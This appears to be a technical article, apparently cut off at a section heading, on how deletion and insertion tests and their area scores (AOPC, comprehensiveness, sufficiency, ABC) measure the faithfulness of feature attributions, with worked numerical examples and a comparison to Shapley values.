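# Area under the degradation curve as a single score for the faithfulness of explanations

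## Feature rankings, faithfulness and removal tests

Researchers use the area under the degradation curve to judge feature attributions, which explain a single output of an AI model by giving every feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column of a table) a number for its importance to that output. To compute the area, a researcher removes the features in order of their supposed importance, records how far the output falls, and measures the area under the resulting curve. A single score is appealing because dozens of attribution methods exist and they often contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

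*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives an example of an attribution. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labelled a photograph of sheep as containing both sheep and a cow. To explain the "cow" label, the paper's method hides random parts of the image thousands of times, records the probability of "cow" each time, and scores each pixel by the average probability over the trials that left it visible. The high scores fell on a black sheep among the white ones. Researchers usually display such scores as a heatmap, with colours drawn over the image.

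For text, the features are words instead of pixels. Suppose a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative gives the fragment "a terrible piece of film" a 0.95 probability of being negative. An attribution might score "terrible" at 0.70, "film" at 0.12, "piece" at 0.08, "of" at 0.03 and "a" at 0.02. These numbers are invented, but the phrase comes from a real review in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), where the attribution method being tested selected it along with "nothing positive".

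Sorting the scores from highest to lowest gives a ranking, which is all that a removal test uses. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) even define a heatmap as an ordered list of image locations. Negative scores mark features that count against the output, and papers can rank these features differently even when the attribution is the same. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) sorted by the signed score, which puts them last. Sarpong and Commey describe an ordering by size regardless of sign, which can put strong counter-evidence near the front.

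### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects what the model's output depends on, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong. They also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. People would do better at their task with this system because the highlighted punctuation would lead them to distrust wrong answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

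Faithfulness matters most where someone uses the explanation as evidence about the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives the examples of a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, a developer looking for the spurious feature behind an error, and US lenders, who must by law tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The paper also shows that researchers measure faithfulness with several formulas, which can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

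For most models, nobody has a list of each feature's true importance against which to check an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people cannot supply one, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Outlines that people draw around objects are no substitute. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier relies partly on the road, a correct heatmap marks the road, but comparing the heatmap with the car's outline counts that as a mistake. Bach and colleagues met the same problem with handwritten digits. Blank space to the left of a "3" received high scores because strokes there would make the digit an "8", and flipping the highest-scored pixels did turn threes into eights.

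*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) treats some systems as faithful by construction, because one model picks out snippets of a text and a second model receives only those snippets. For ordinary models, evidence of faithfulness has to be indirect, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem.

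A removal test uses the model's behaviour as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input matter more than others. If the claim is right, removing the parts that supposedly matter most should change the output, which anyone with access to the model can check. They tie this reasoning to the assumption, which they do not endorse, that the parts contribute independently of one another. Parts often don't contribute independently. For example, "not bad" is praise, though neither word is praise alone. When the combined effect of several features differs from the sum of their separate effects, the features are said to interact. The effect of removing one of them then depends on which others have already been removed.

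### A removal test, step by step

Petsiuk and colleagues print their deletion test as a short algorithm. In words, it runs as follows.

1. Compute the attribution for the full input and rank the features.
2. Run the model on the full input and record its output for the class under explanation.
3. Replace the top-ranked feature with something uninformative. An image has tens of thousands of pixels, so in practice this step replaces a batch of them.
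4. Run the same model on the altered input and record its output for the same class.
5. Go on to the next feature in the ranking, and repeat until none of the original features is left.

The recorded outputs, plotted against the share of features removed, form the degradation curve. Nobody retrains the model along the way, and the ranking from the first step stays fixed. For the film fragment, the outputs might look like this (the numbers are again invented):

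| Words removed | Probability of "negative", "terrible" removed first | Probability of "negative", "terrible" removed last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The middle column follows the attribution's ranking from the top, or most-relevant-first, so a good ranking should make the curve drop early. The right-hand column follows the ranking from the bottom, or least-relevant-first, so a good ranking should keep the output high for as long as possible. An area score is essentially the average height of such a curve, here about 0.59 and 0.86 respectively. Real curves can fall very fast. In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) point to an image in *RISE* where covering about 4% of the pixels, in the heatmap's order, was enough to change the classification.

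Deletion means removing features from the full input. Insertion starts from an emptied input and puts the features back, usually the most important first, so that a good ranking makes the output rise early. Inserting the best features first produces the same altered inputs as deleting the worst features first, in reverse order, provided that the emptied features look the same in both tests. Papers also differ in the order they use for deletion. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), Møller, Ibragimov and Igel give a formula for the deletion curve that removes the lowest-ranked features first, whereas Petsiuk and colleagues remove the highest-ranked first. A reader comparing deletion scores across papers has to check which order each one used.

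An image classifier cannot accept an image with holes, so each removed pixel needs a replacement value, which many authors call the baseline or reference. Bach and colleagues flipped black pixels to white and white to black. Samek and colleagues filled small squares with random values, while Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion. With text, a researcher can drop the word or put a mask token in its place. No choice is neutral, and Bach and colleagues remark that a grey box hides a flower but not a grey road or the fur of a koala. The altered image may also be an out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike the model's training data, and the model may respond to it erratically.

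Evaluators must also choose which output to record. Most classifiers first compute a raw score for each class, the logit, and then convert the logits of all classes into probabilities that add up to 1. When one class is far ahead, a large change in its logit barely changes its probability. With two classes, a logit 10 points above the other gives a probability of 0.99995. Removing a feature that adds 5 points to this lead lowers the probability only to 0.993, but removing a second such feature lowers it to 0.5. The two features look equally important on a curve of logits, while the first hardly shows on a curve of probabilities. Petsiuk and colleagues recorded the probability, and *LAYER* (2025), a medical-imaging study of low back pain, recorded the logit. In *MorphoSHAP*, Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026) compute attributions for the logit but test them on the probability, so the explanation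 and the test concern slightly different quantities.

### From pixel-flipping to a standard test

The test began as a check on layer-wise relevance propagation, a method devised by Bach and colleagues that passes a network's output backwards through its layers and divides it among the input pixels. They wanted to show that the resulting scores reflected the pixels' importance to the classifier, so they flipped pixels in 1,011 handwritten threes and 983 fours. Support for the correct digit fell sharply when they flipped the highest-scored pixels first, but only slowly when they started with pixels scored near zero. Samek and colleagues, largely the same team, applied the test to photographs. They overwrote 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels, 15.7% of each image, on 5,040 images from each of three collections. They called the average drop in output over all steps and images the area over the perturbation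 curve, or AOPC. Petsiuk and colleagues later continued the removal until no pixels were left, added a test that inserts pixels instead, and scored each image by the area under its curve.

All three papers presented the test together with a method that did well on it. Layer-wise relevance propagation beat both rivals on AOPC in all three image collections. On ResNet50, RISE did better than LIME, an older method that fits a simple model around one input, with a deletion area of 0.108 against 0.122 and an insertion area of 0.727 against 0.694. This doesn't prove bias. Samek and colleagues argue that their test rests on an assumption independent of the principle behind layer-wise relevance propagation, and that seems right. The same defence is harder to make for RISE, which computes its scores by masking an image and recording the class probability, which is nearly what the test does.

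DeYoung and colleagues extended the procedure to text with ERASER, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each answer. They defined comprehensiveness as the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency as the drop when only those words remain. A faithful ranking should have high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. Following Samek and colleagues, they averaged each measure over cuts at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, and kept the name AOPC. The results illustrated the difference between plausible and faithful explanations. Attention weights, which a language model computes internally as it combines words, matched the human markings better than LIME or simple gradients on five of the seven datasets, but scored below LIME on comprehensiveness on all seven. DeYoung and colleagues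 did not claim that their measures were the best available, and called how to measure faithfulness an open question.

The area score nonetheless remains in routine use. Prabhakaran and colleagues, presenting a new image method in September 2026, report insertion and deletion areas on five datasets and three model architectures and describe this as standard practice. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the score to measure how removing attention layers from a language model affects the faithfulness of explanations, with AOPC versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency over the top 10 to 50% of words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* raises doubts about the score but still reports insertion and deletion areas, although its own method does slightly worse on insertion. It attributes this to small amounts of noise that swap the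 order of words.

Two papers from autumn 2026 go further and make the score part of the goal. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce heatmaps that directly maximise the insertion area, and they state their assumption that faithfulness in this sense is desirable. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, study large models that reason in text about images. They compare their method with seven earlier ones on six benchmarks, report a mean insertion area 7.1% higher and a deletion area 18.0% lower, and conclude that their attributions are more faithful. They define a faithful attribution as a ranking whose top items, when removed, make the likelihood of the model's response drop faster. This definition makes an explanation with a better deletion curve more faithful by stipulation, so the deletion test is no longer a proxy for faithfulness.

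## How the curve becomes one number

A removal test produces a list of outputs, one for each step, and an area score is some average of that list. The model's output is y₀ on the full input, y₁ after the first step, and so on up to yₙ, when none of the original input is left. The drop at step k is y₀ − yₖ. Papers differ in which steps they average, what they divide by and what level they measure the curve from. Most of these choices are harmless, but a few can change which explanation scores best.

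A small example helps to tell them apart. Take a linear model whose output is the sum of four feature effects, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so that the full input gives 1.0 and the emptied input gives 0. With a correct ranking, the features go in that order:

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Drop so far | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

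### Areas over and under the curve

The simplest score is the plain mean of the four drops, 3.0 / 4 = 0.75. The AOPC of Samek and colleagues is almost the same thing. For a test with m removal steps, the formula for one image is

AOPC = [(y₀ − y₀) + (y₀ − y₁) + … + (y₀ − yₘ)] / (m + 1),

and they then take the mean over all images. The first term is always zero, since step 0 removes nothing, but it still counts in the division. The example therefore scores 3.0 / 5 = 0.60. A high AOPC is good when the most relevant features go first.

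Petsiuk and colleagues measure the area under the curve instead. They plot the output against the share of pixels removed, from 0 to 1, and their pseudocode leaves the area itself to a generic function. The usual way to compute it is to join neighbouring points with straight lines and add up the resulting trapezoids:

area under the curve = [(y₀ + y₁)/2 + (y₁ + y₂)/2 + … + (yₙ₋₁ + yₙ)/2] / n.

In the example, the four terms are 0.80, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05, so the area under the curve is 1.5 / 4 = 0.375. The area over the curve, up to the starting height of 1.0, is 0.625. For deletion, a smaller area under the curve is better. On any given input, this is equivalent to preferring a larger area over the curve, because the two areas always add up to the starting height y₀. For insertion, a larger area under the curve is better.

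Hama and colleagues report a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross that their classifier recognised. They interpret this to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the model completely stops recognising the bird. This is exactly right if the model's confidence stays at 1 until 27% of the pixels are removed and then drops straight to zero, but a curve that falls gradually can have the same area.

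### When the convention can change the winner

The same curve has scored 0.75, 0.60 and 0.625 under the three conventions, but the choice of convention doesn't change which of two feature rankings for one input scores higher, provided both tests run to the end. Let S be the sum of the n drops and D the total drop, y₀ − yₙ. The plain mean is S / n, the mean that counts the starting point is S / (n + 1), and the trapezoid area over the curve is (S − D/2) / n. Both tests begin with the same full input and finish with the same emptied one, so n and D don't depend on the ranking, and the ranking with the larger S scores higher in all three cases. Hama and colleagues likewise observe that leaving out the first point, the last point or both shifts the area under every ranking's curve by the same amount.

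Stopping early is different. If the test on the four-feature model ends after two removals, the plain mean is (0.4 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.55, and D is now the drop at the stopping point, which does depend on the ranking. Two imperfect rankings show the consequence:

| Order of effects removed | Mean drop, all four steps | Mean drop, first two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.650 | 0.45 |
| 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.675 | 0.40 |

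The second ranking is better over the full run and worse over the first half. When a test stops early, the choice between a plain mean and trapezoids also affects how rankings compare. After two steps, a ranking that begins with 0.4 and 0.1 has a plain mean of 0.45, and one that begins with 0.3 and 0.4 has a plain mean of 0.50, but both have a trapezoid area of 0.325.

Stopping early can still be reasonable. Samek and colleagues ended their test after 100 squares because they were interested in the highly relevant regions and did not think the order of the irrelevant ones was important. DEEL, the research project behind the explainability library Xplique, similarly tells users in the library's documentation that lowering the maximum percentage of features removed may make the score more relevant. It also warns that this setting and the number of steps "may drastically change the score". Readers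 therefore need to know the stopping point when a paper reports an area.

### A few fixed percentages of words

DeYoung and colleagues had a practical problem with text. The documents in their benchmark averaged 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) in one dataset and 4,761 in another, so removing one word at a time would have produced curves with wildly different numbers of steps. That is why they used only five cuts (1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%), and their formula is

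score = (drop₀ + drop₁ + drop₂ + drop₃ + drop₄ + drop₅) / 6.

The same formula is used for comprehensiveness, where a high score is good, and for sufficiency, where a low score is good. Drop₀ is the drop when no tokens are selected. For comprehensiveness it is zero, as in Samek and colleagues' formula, because no tokens are removed. For sufficiency, taken literally, selecting no tokens means showing the model an empty text, so Drop₀ equals the total drop D, which is again the same for every ranking.

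On film reviews, for example, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings. Scores can also be negative. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's sufficiency was −0.079, so on average the model was more confident of its answer with only the selected words than with the whole passage.

This average weights the ranking differently from an area over evenly spaced steps. Suppose the effects of the words in a 100-word text simply add up. If a test removes one word at a time until none are left, the effect of the top word counts in 100 drops, that of the 30th word in 71 and that of the 80th in 21. (This pattern follows from a formula that Hama and colleagues derive for additive models. In the four-feature example, the formula gives 4 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 3.0, the sum of the drops.) With the five cuts,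 the top word counts five times, the 30th once and the 80th never. In a text of 16 tokens, 5% is less than one token, so an implementation has to round it to one token or none.

### Insertion and deletion

Most-relevant-first insertion and least-relevant-first deletion trace the same curve in opposite directions if they use the same replacement values. After i insertions, or n − i deletions, the input contains the i top-ranked features and replacement values everywhere else, so the model's output is the same and the two areas are equal.

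DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, records this equivalence in its online catalogue of metrics for explanations, and Møller and colleagues derive it formally. In their notation, the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area, because their deletion curve plots how much of the original output the model has lost and their insertion curve plots how much it has kept. The equality is exact when the areas are computed with trapezoids. Møller and colleagues instead take a plain mean over the n steps, which includes a different end point in each direction and so leaves a discrepancy of D / n. This discrepancy is the same for every ranking. It is 0.25 in the four-feature example and at most 0.00002 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

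Møller and colleagues point out that the replacement values often differ in practice, and their own evaluation uses the two different values that Petsiuk and colleagues chose.

The equivalence does not cover the usual pair of tests, which insert the most relevant features first and also delete the most relevant first. Halfway through, the model receives the top half of the ranking in the insertion test and the bottom half in the deletion test. For an additive model this makes no difference, because the bottom half's output is the full output minus the top half's. In the four-feature example, the insertion area is 0.625 and the deletion area is 0.375, which add up to 1. But consider a model that outputs 1 if feature A or feature B is present and 0 otherwise, regardless of feature C. The rankings A, B, C and A, C, B have identical insertion curves, since A alone brings the output to 1. Their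 deletion curves differ, because the output falls to 0 after two removals under the first ranking and after three under the second.

Deletion and insertion areas also favour different methods in real results. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) introduced a method that scores each patch of an image by how strongly the output depends, statistically, on whether the patch is visible, and compared it with ten others on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet50, the more accurate of the method's two versions had the best deletion area, 0.105 against 0.114 for RISE, while RISE had the best insertion area, 0.554 against 0.481. Novello and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which they support with example images. Deletion may favour sharp heatmaps, which pick out the decisive region immediately, while insertion may favour more spread-out ones, which also include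 secondary evidence.

One option is to subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, so that a high score is good. If both tests use the same replacement value, this score equals the area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first deletion curves, which DFKI lists as ABPC. The four-feature example scores 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25. The film fragment "a terrible piece of film" scores 0.86 − 0.59 = 0.27, using the average heights given earlier.

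The difference between the two areas depends mostly on insertion, though, because insertion areas vary more. Across the methods that Novello and colleagues ran on ResNet50, insertion areas range from 0.357 to 0.554, and deletion areas only from 0.105 to 0.186. RISE has the highest difference, 0.440. Their new method has the best deletion area but scores only 0.376, below even VarGrad, a gradient-based method that scores 0.393.

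### Measuring from a straight line

Hama and colleagues wanted to use these tests on models that predict quantities, such as house prices. A price does not fall to zero when the evaluator replaces the features of one house with those of another, so most of the area under the curve would just be the price itself. They measure from a straight line that joins the two ends of the curve instead, and call the result the area between the curves, or ABC:

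ABC = (y₀ + y₁ + … + yₙ) − (n + 1)(y₀ + yₙ)/2.

The first part is the area under the curve as a plain sum, and the second is the matching sum for the line. This version is for insertion, which the paper defines as an order meant to push the output up as early as possible. For deletion, an order meant to push the output down as early as possible, reversing the sign makes a high score good in both cases. The areas are the same whichever of the two houses the evaluator starts from.

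In the four-feature example, the line passes through 1.0, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The curve lies below it by 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15 at the three middle points, so the deletion ABC is 0.5, or 0.125 when divided by the number of features, n. The score has the same units as the output. For a model that predicts prices in dollars, ABC divided by n is in dollars per feature.

If the model is additive, the ABC averages exactly zero over random orders, which makes the line a natural zero point. This no longer holds when features interact, as in a model that outputs 1 only when both of its two features are present. Removing either one brings the output to 0, so the curve runs 1, 0, 0 and lies 0.5 below the line at its middle point. Both possible rankings get a deletion ABC of 0.5, even though neither is better than the other. Hama and colleagues prove that the sum of the insertion and deletion ABCs averages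 zero over random orders, whatever the interactions. In this example the insertion ABC is −0.5, so the sum is zero. The sum is again the area between two curves, one for each order.

For the four-feature model with its correct ranking, the scores compare as follows.

| Score | Value | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean of the drops | 0.75 | high |
| AOPC with the starting point counted | 0.60 | high |
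| Trapezoid area over the deletion curve | 0.625 | high |
| Trapezoid area under the deletion curve | 0.375 | low |
| Trapezoid area under the insertion curve | 0.625 | high |
| Insertion area minus deletion area | 0.25 | high |
| Deletion area measured from the straight line, per feature | 0.125 | high |
| Plain mean of the drops, stopped after two steps | 0.55 | high |

### From one input to many

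Published scores are nearly always averages over hundreds or thousands of inputs. Samek and colleagues average the curves of all images, while Petsiuk and colleagues compute an area for each image. If every curve is measured at the same fractions of features removed, the mean of the areas equals the area under the mean curve, because an area is a weighted sum of the curve's heights and the order of summing over steps and images doesn't matter.

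The average of the inputs' scores no longer equals the score of their mean curve once the evaluator normalises each input, for instance by dividing its drops by its own total drop. For example, one input might have drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, and another 0.02, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.20. Without normalisation, they score 0.75 and 0.10, which average 0.425, and the mean curve also scores 0.425. After normalisation, they score 0.75 and 0.50, which average 0.625. Normalising the mean curve instead gives 0.425 / 0.60, or about 0.71, because the input with the larger total drop has more weight in that curve.

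Texts of different lengths cause a milder version of the same problem. Dividing by n + 1 instead of n shrinks the score of a 4-word text by a fifth and that of a 100-word text by about 1%. The choice of divisor can't change which of two rankings scores better on a single text, but it changes how much each text contributes to the average, which could change which ranking scores better overall when the averages are close.

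### One name for several scores

Recent papers use the familiar names for different calculations. In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) present SEAMS, a method that searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve a model's output. They first report the usual pair of areas. When SEAMS explains the class probability of a small vision transformer, its insertion area is 0.822, its deletion area is 0.257 (low is good), and the difference is 0.565. They then compare SEAMS with nine other methods on a test they call pixel deletion, for which they also cite the RISE paper. This test removes the least relevant pixels first, replaces them with the average colour and integrates the class probability from 0 to 90% of pixels removed. A high area is therefore good, and SEAMS scores highest, with 68.1 percentage points on one model and 71.6 on another.

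By the equivalence above, the second test is an insertion test run backwards. It stops when only the top-ranked 10% of the pixels remain, so we can learn little from the area alone about the order of those pixels. Trędowicz and colleagues report the model's output at that point separately.

The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) keeps the names comprehensiveness and sufficiency but counts changed predictions instead of measuring probabilities. In its main comparison of explanation types, comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which removing the top-ranked words changes the predicted class, and sufficiency is the share in which the top-ranked words alone preserve it. Both are averages over many cut-offs and texts. High sufficiency is therefore good, the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues' convention. The two versions can score the same curve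 very differently. Over the first three removals in the film fragment, the average drop is large, at 0.42, but the probability of "negative" stays above 0.5, so the predicted class never changes and the thesis's comprehensiveness would be zero.

The thesis builds its own version because it compares explanations that rank single words with others that rank pairs of words or pairs of phrases. The top five phrase pairs cover many more words than the top five words, so removing the same number of items from each explanation would favour phrases. At each cut-off, the thesis instead removes the same number of words for every type of explanation.

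Smaller differences in method also make scores hard to compare between papers. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* averages over the top 10 to 50% of words, whereas DeYoung and colleagues began at 1%, and both call the result AOPC. DEEL notes that if the evaluator records a loss, which rises as the model does worse, a lower insertion score is better. On ResNet50, RISE had an insertion area of 0.727 in the paper that introduced it and 0.554 in Novello and colleagues' table, while its deletion area was nearly the same (0.108 and 0.114). The two studies used different software, different sets of ImageNet photographs and separately distributed copies of the network, so the cause of the insertion gap is unclear. That gap is larger than RISE's lead over any of its three rivals in the original paper, which suggests that areas copied from one paper's table into another's mean very little.

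### The practical case for a single number

Instead of computing an area, researchers could remove the top 10% of features and report the drop, but someone would have to choose the 10%. DeYoung and colleagues averaged their scores over five cuts partly to avoid relying on one threshold. They also describe a version with a single cut-off, set to the average length of the passages that people had marked in each dataset. That cut-off is reasonable, but it makes a test of faithfulness depend on human judgements of relevance.

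Results for SEAMS show how much the choice of cut-off can matter. Its search for pixels can run for any number of steps. When only the top 10% of pixels are kept, the probability of the correct class is 79.6% after 50 steps and 73.1% after 500. Over the same range, the pixel-deletion area rises from 64.9 to 68.3. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search produces a sparser mask, which ranks fewer pixels and so does worse on a test that keeps a fixed share of them. The two tests also fill in missing pixels differently, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, an evaluator who looked only at the 10% mark would have concluded that the extra computation made the explanation worse.

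The area also reflects the whole ranking, provided the test runs to the end. The main alternative in the RISE paper, the pointing game, checks only whether the highest-scored pixel falls inside a human-drawn box around the object. Counting how many features must be removed before the prediction changes also avoids choosing a cut-off, but it ignores the order of the remaining features.

The score needs no labels either. Samek and colleagues explain and track whichever class the model predicts, so they don't need to know the correct one. Petsiuk and colleagues could compute deletion and insertion areas on ImageNet photographs that had no object outlines, which the pointing game requires.

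The main practical burden is computation. Removing the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one at a time takes more than 50,000 runs of the model. Even with only 100 steps per image, Samek and colleagues needed about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation to test two configurations on 5,040 images. Because the score is an average, an evaluator can estimate it from a sample of steps. Møller and colleagues show that the mean output at randomly chosen steps is an unbiased estimate of the area, and they bound its error. For outputs between 0 and 1, their bound implies that an estimate from 200 random steps is within 0.1 of the true area at least 96% of the time. This is a worst-case guarantee, but it is too loose to separate RISE from LIME on a single image, since their deletion areas on ResNet50 differed by 0.014. Averaging over many images makes such small differences easier to detect.

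Finally, single numbers fit in tables. Novello and colleagues used one table to report deletion and insertion areas for eleven methods, one of them in two versions, on four image classifiers, along with the running time of each. Showing the same results as curves would take 96 plots, and readers would have to judge by eye which curves fell fastest.

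## Which rankings get the best score

For any given model, input and replacement value, at least one order of the features gets the best possible score. Looking at this order shows what the area score rewards. In simple models, it is the order most people would call correct. When features interact, the best order for the insertion test can differ from the best order for the deletion test, and either can differ from other sensible rankings.

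### Additive models

In an additive model, each feature adds a fixed amount to the output, whatever else is present. The insertion area is largest when features go in from the largest effect to the smallest, because earlier features count at more steps. Swapping two adjacent features changes only one recorded output, by the difference between their effects, so putting the larger effect first always increases the area. Features with negative effects therefore belong at the end, and sorting by absolute effect loses area whenever it puts a large negative effect before a smaller positive one.

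This is also the order of the features' Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it is used to divide a team's winnings among the players. In a model, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is inserted, taken over every possible order of inserting the features. In an additive model the change is the same in every order, so the Shapley value is the feature's effect. SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods, estimates Shapley values.

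Hama and colleagues prove that the same order is best for any increasing function of an additive model. The main example is logistic regression, which adds up the features' effects in log-odds and converts the total into a probability. Suppose the emptied input has log-odds of −3 and three features add 3, 2 and 1. Inserting them in that order gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.95. Inserting the second feature before the first gives 0.05, 0.27, 0.88 and 0.95. The features interact on the probability scale, since the first adds 0.45 when inserted first and 0.61 when inserted second. But a higher total always means a higher probability, and inserting the features with the largest effects first gives the highest total at every step, so that order is still best. The proof also covers loglinear models and naive Bayes classifiers. If the function is smooth, integrated gradients also finds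 the best order. This method adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from the replacement values to the actual input.

### How interactions enter the area

For two features, the interaction is the output with both present, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither. It is zero if the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. It is positive if the joint effect is greater, as with the two words of "not bad", and negative if it is smaller, as it might be for "great" and "superb" in a film review, because they convey much the same thing. For a larger group, the interaction is what remains of the group's effect after subtracting the effects of all the smaller groups inside it.

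Hama and colleagues derive a formula for the area in terms of these quantities. Treat a single feature's effect as the interaction of a group of one, and take the area as the plain sum of all n + 1 outputs. Then

area = (n + 1) × starting output + sum over all groups of (n + 1 − L) × interaction of the group,

where L is the position in the order of the group's last member. An interaction counts for nothing until the last member of its group has gone in, and it counts at every step from then on. To get a large insertion area, an order should therefore complete the groups with positive interactions early, and hold back at least one member of each group with a negative interaction for as long as possible. These aims can conflict with each other and with putting large single effects first.

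The paper uses a case with three features to show that sorting by Shapley value doesn't always maximise the area. The single effects are 3, 2 and 1, the first two features have an interaction of −1.5, and the emptied input gives 0. The outputs are as follows.

| Features present | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |

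The Shapley value splits an interaction equally among the members of its group, so features 1 and 2 each lose 0.75. The Shapley values are then 2.25, 1.25 and 1, which gives the order 1, 2, 3. By the formula, this order has an insertion area of 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1.5) = 11. The order 1, 3, 2 has an area of 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 1 × (−1.5) = 11.5, the highest of all six orders. The Shapley order would also miss the highest area with any other interaction between −2 and −1, but this can only happen with at least three features.

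Deletion reverses the preference. The table below gives the sums for both tests, removing the features most-relevant-first in the deletion test.

| Order | Outputs during insertion | Sum (high is good) | Outputs during deletion | Sum (low is good) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 3, 3.5, 4.5 | 11 | 4.5, 3, 1, 0 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 4, 4.5 | 11.5 | 4.5, 3, 2, 0 | 9.5 | 2 |

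Feature 2 mostly repeats feature 1, so it adds little once feature 1 is in place but is the best evidence left once feature 1 is gone. Insertion therefore ranks feature 2 last and deletion ranks it second, and both rankings make sense. In this case the Shapley order has the best deletion area and the best difference between the two areas.

A feature's Shapley value averages its contribution over every set of other features that might already be present (four sets in this example), whereas the area uses only the contribution that occurs in the chosen order. Hama and colleagues don't call either measure wrong. They describe the two as reasonable proxies for each other, and their experiments mostly support this. They compared six attribution methods for a neural network that predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 columns of data, using 391 houses held out from training. Kernel SHAP, which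 estimates Shapley values by sampling, had the best insertion score, followed by integrated gradients. On deletion, these two were practically tied with a third method, DeepLIFT. Sorting the columns by the plain gradient, which is the model's sensitivity to a tiny change in each one, did worse than a random order.

### When one ranking is best at every cut-off

For the additive models above, the order that is best on average is also best at every step. Møller and colleagues give a more general condition for this, which they call monotonicity. For each number k, find the k features that best preserve the output when all the others are missing. If these sets are nested, so that the best single feature belongs to the best pair, the best pair to the best three, and so on, then adding the features in that sequence gives the highest possible output at every step. No other ranking can then have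 a larger insertion area, or score higher under a different weighting of the steps, such as stopping early or using DeYoung and colleagues' five cuts.

The nesting condition is weaker than additivity. It holds in the three-feature example, where the best single feature is 1 and the best pair is 1 and 3, which gives the order 1, 3, 2. The corresponding condition for deletion also holds there, but gives the order 1, 2, 3. Nesting therefore guarantees that each test has a clear best ranking, but not that the same ranking is best on both.

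Positive interactions can easily break the nesting. In an invented example, a bicycle classifier gives a probability of 0 for one wheel, 0.9 for both wheels, 0.4 for the saddle with or without one wheel, and 1.0 for all three parts. The best single part is the saddle, but the best pair is the two wheels, so a ranking that starts with the saddle is best at the first step but gives 0.4 instead of 0.9 at the second. Inserting the wheels first gives outputs of 0, 0.9 and 1.0, which add up to 1.9. Inserting the saddle first gives 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, which add up to 1.8. If the saddle gave 0.6 instead of 0.4, the saddle-first sum would be 2.2, and that ranking would score best. Without nesting, the area balances gains at some cut-offs against losses at others, and choices such as where to stop can decide which ranking scores best.

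Møller and colleagues concede that nesting is arguably unrealistic for many real models, but they argue that anyone who presents a single heatmap implicitly assumes it, because otherwise they would need a different map for each cut-off. This is true of anyone who reads the top ten pixels of a heatmap as the best possible set of ten, but not of everyone who presents one. A map of Shapley values shows average contributions, and someone can draw one without believing that its top ten pixels are the best set.

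### Searching for the best order

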